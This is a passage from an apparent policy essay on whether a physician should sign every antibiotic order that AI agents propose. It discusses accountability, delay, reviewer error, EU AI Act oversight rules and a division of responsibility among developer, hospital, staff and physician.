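In medicine, the usual reason for leaving the final decision to a person is accountability. A harmed patient can ask the physician for an explanation, and a professional body can discipline the physician. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that agents make it easy to lose track of who is responsible, because many people contribute to a result that none of them fully controls. They also object to explaining a failure by calling the system "autonomous", since people chose its goals, set its permissions and deployed it.

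That last point weakens the case for a signature on every order. If people are behind everything the system does, a hospital can answer for it without anyone approving each result, just as it can answer for a faulty infusion pump without anyone approving every drop. Accountability requires an identifiable party with the power to prevent harm and a duty to put it right. A signature adds something only if the signer has to consider the individual patient and can refuse. The signer can then explain why this dose seemed right for this woman, which the hospital's general responsibility doesn't provide.

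People also have information that the system lacks. A physician may see that a patient is confused, or remember that she lives alone and can't come back for a blood test. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may explain the Boston clinicians' advantage on practicality and cost. That advantage may shrink as developers give agents access to records, voice and video. It is also a better reason to ask people for information before the agents start than to give people the last word.

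Some choices depend on values, such as how much risk of bleeding to accept for a faster cure, and the patient has the most right to a say in them. The physician and patient can discuss the choices they foresee, and the physician can put the answers in the intent statement. But the agents may find that the only schedule with a low bleeding risk requires three more days in hospital, which nobody had discussed. A human decision is hard to replace in such a case, because no earlier instruction covers it and the patient may care a great deal. The physician should then ask her instead of guessing what she would want.

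The fourth reason is that systems can fail in ways their designers never tested. A person has different weaknesses from a language model and may notice that an order makes no sense. However, people are poor at spotting rare errors in a long series of good results, as Anthropic found in its experiment, though they may be more useful once failures repeat. A physician who finds two strange orders in a morning can ask the hospital to suspend the system, provided she has a quick way to do so and someone on duty will act on her request. None of the AMIE studies tested this.

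Together, these reasons support having a person with the relevant facts decide matters that the agents can't settle. They give much less support to requiring a routine signature from someone who has neither the time nor the information to disagree.

### Three reasons against a signature

The first objection is delay. Physicians' time is scarce, and the live supervision in Boston occupied a physician for the whole of every conversation. Vedadi and colleagues mention a chat service called Mo in which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes, which also limits how many patients it can serve. g-AMIE lets physicians review cases when it suits them, so they don't have to be present, but the patient still has to wait. If an infection is getting worse, waiting a few hours could do more harm than a slightly imperfect dose.

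In *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) call the work of checking fluent but unreliable text a "verification tax". They propose that experienced nurses with advanced training check notes and patient messages first, and that physicians decide on diagnoses, medication changes and orders. This separates verifying the details from holding final accountability, two jobs that a signature tends to combine. The proposal would work only if nurses had protected time for checking. Otherwise, Miura and colleagues warn, the burden would simply shift to them. They haven't tested the idea in a clinic.

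Drug orders must have an authorised prescriber, so nurses could shorten the physician's review but not remove it. A standard first dose that the physician authorises in advance would still limit the harm of waiting.

A second objection is that reviewers introduce errors. The g-AMIE trial supports this objection, which will probably become more important as agents improve. One response is to remove the reviewer. Another is to put her changes through the same software check as the agents' proposals. She keeps the authority to overrule the software, but a typing error is less likely to reach the patient.

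The power to refuse an order is also different from the power to rewrite it. A physician who suspects a mistake can send the order back with a question instead of working out the right dose herself at the end of a long shift. This reduces the risk that she gets the new dose wrong, but a mistaken refusal delays treatment that the patient needs. A hospital should measure both kinds of error. The edits in the g-AMIE trial don't show how well the physicians would have done if they could only accept, question or refuse.

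The third objection is that responsibility may fall on a person who had little control over what an automated system did. Elish (2019) makes this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which studies several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

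A physician who signs the orders could easily end up with her name on every mistake, while the hospital gets faster orders and the developer gets a customer. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, reports a similar imbalance in studies of mixed teams, where people tend to take responsibility for failures while the system as a whole gets credit for successes. The review also warns that oversight may become a formality with little influence over the outcome.

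Yet removing the signature might just shift the blame to the nurse who gave the dose, who would have even less control over it. The better reply to Elish's argument is to make responsibility match control. The physician should answer for what she could see, understand and change, and the hospital and the developer should answer for the rest. Hospitals would have to agree to this before anything goes wrong, because afterwards everyone else involved has a reason to blame the physician who signed.

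The objections are strongest where the system is demonstrably better than its reviewers, delay is dangerous and no value judgement remains. Some medical decisions may already meet those conditions, but neither AMIE study shows that antibiotic orders do. A convincing case for dropping the physician's signature would need a trial, large enough to include rare failures, that compared patients' outcomes with and without it. Until then, it seems safer to keep the signature and improve what the physician sees before signing.

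### What the law requires, and when

In the EU, a rule on human oversight will apply to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Its official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

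- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exceptions for policing, migration and border control. A drug-ordering system could therefore comply with the article without a signature on every order, if people had another effective way to oversee it.

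A signature wouldn't guarantee compliance, for example if the screen hid the patient's weight used to calculate the dose. The provision on automation bias is probably the weakest of the five. It requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of this bias, but training didn't fully protect the physicians in the Pakistan trial from it.

Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two new dates. High-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including employment, credit and critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Software that proposes drug doses for individual patients would probably count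 as a medical device, so the later date is more likely to apply to the medication system.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management. Developers therefore still have little official guidance on what counts as effective oversight, for example, on how often a reviewer must catch a planted error.

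The European Commission's *Article 26* will require hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This duty seems at least as important as the design rules for the medication system. A hospital that gave a physician 200 orders to sign in an hour would find it hard to argue that she had enough support.

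Medicine also has an older professional rule that doesn't depend on the AI Act. Vedadi and colleagues note that established frameworks around the world require a licensed professional to remain responsible for safety-critical decisions about a patient's care. The details vary between countries and between American states. Some workplaces require a physician to co-sign prescriptions proposed by nurse practitioners or junior doctors, and g-AMIE extends that practice to an AI system. The physician in the medication system would therefore normally have to authorise the antibiotic today, regardless of the EU's timetable.

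None of these rules fully settles who pays when a patient is harmed. Medsker and Virmani point out that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims for damage caused by AI easier to prove. Ordinary law on negligence and defective products still applies, but a court may have to work out how much each party contributed to the harm, and the answer will differ between countries.

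### What the physician should answer for

A hospital can't rewrite liability law, but it can decide in advance who is responsible for each part of the medication order and make sure that they can do the job. For the 74-year-old patient, a reasonable division might be:

| Part of the decision | Who answers for it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The software works as described | The developer | Test results, and reports of failures from hospitals |
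| The agents' limits, the dosing ranges, the screen and the staffing | The hospital | Records of errors, and the power to suspend the system |
| The weight, allergies and medicines in the chart | The staff who enter and confirm them | Time with the patient, and a way to mark a fact as unconfirmed |
| The choice of antibiotic, the balance between speed and bleeding, and the decision to go ahead | The physician | The source of each figure, every open question, and enough time to refuse |

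The last row is much narrower than "the order is correct", which no physician could honestly certify after a minute with a draft. By signing, she could instead confirm that she has seen the weight and when it was measured, that she accepts the stated balance of risks, and that no open question remains. If she can't confirm all three, the order should stay a draft.

Suppose the wrong weight of 85 kilograms gets through anyway. If the screen never showed it, the main fault lies with the hospital's design and with whoever entered the number, even though the physician's name is on the order. If the screen showed an unconfirmed 85 and the physician marked it as confirmed without asking anyone, she shares the responsibility. If a nurse had reported the weight as freshly measured, the physician had good reason to believe it, and the hospital should look first at how the weighing went wrong.
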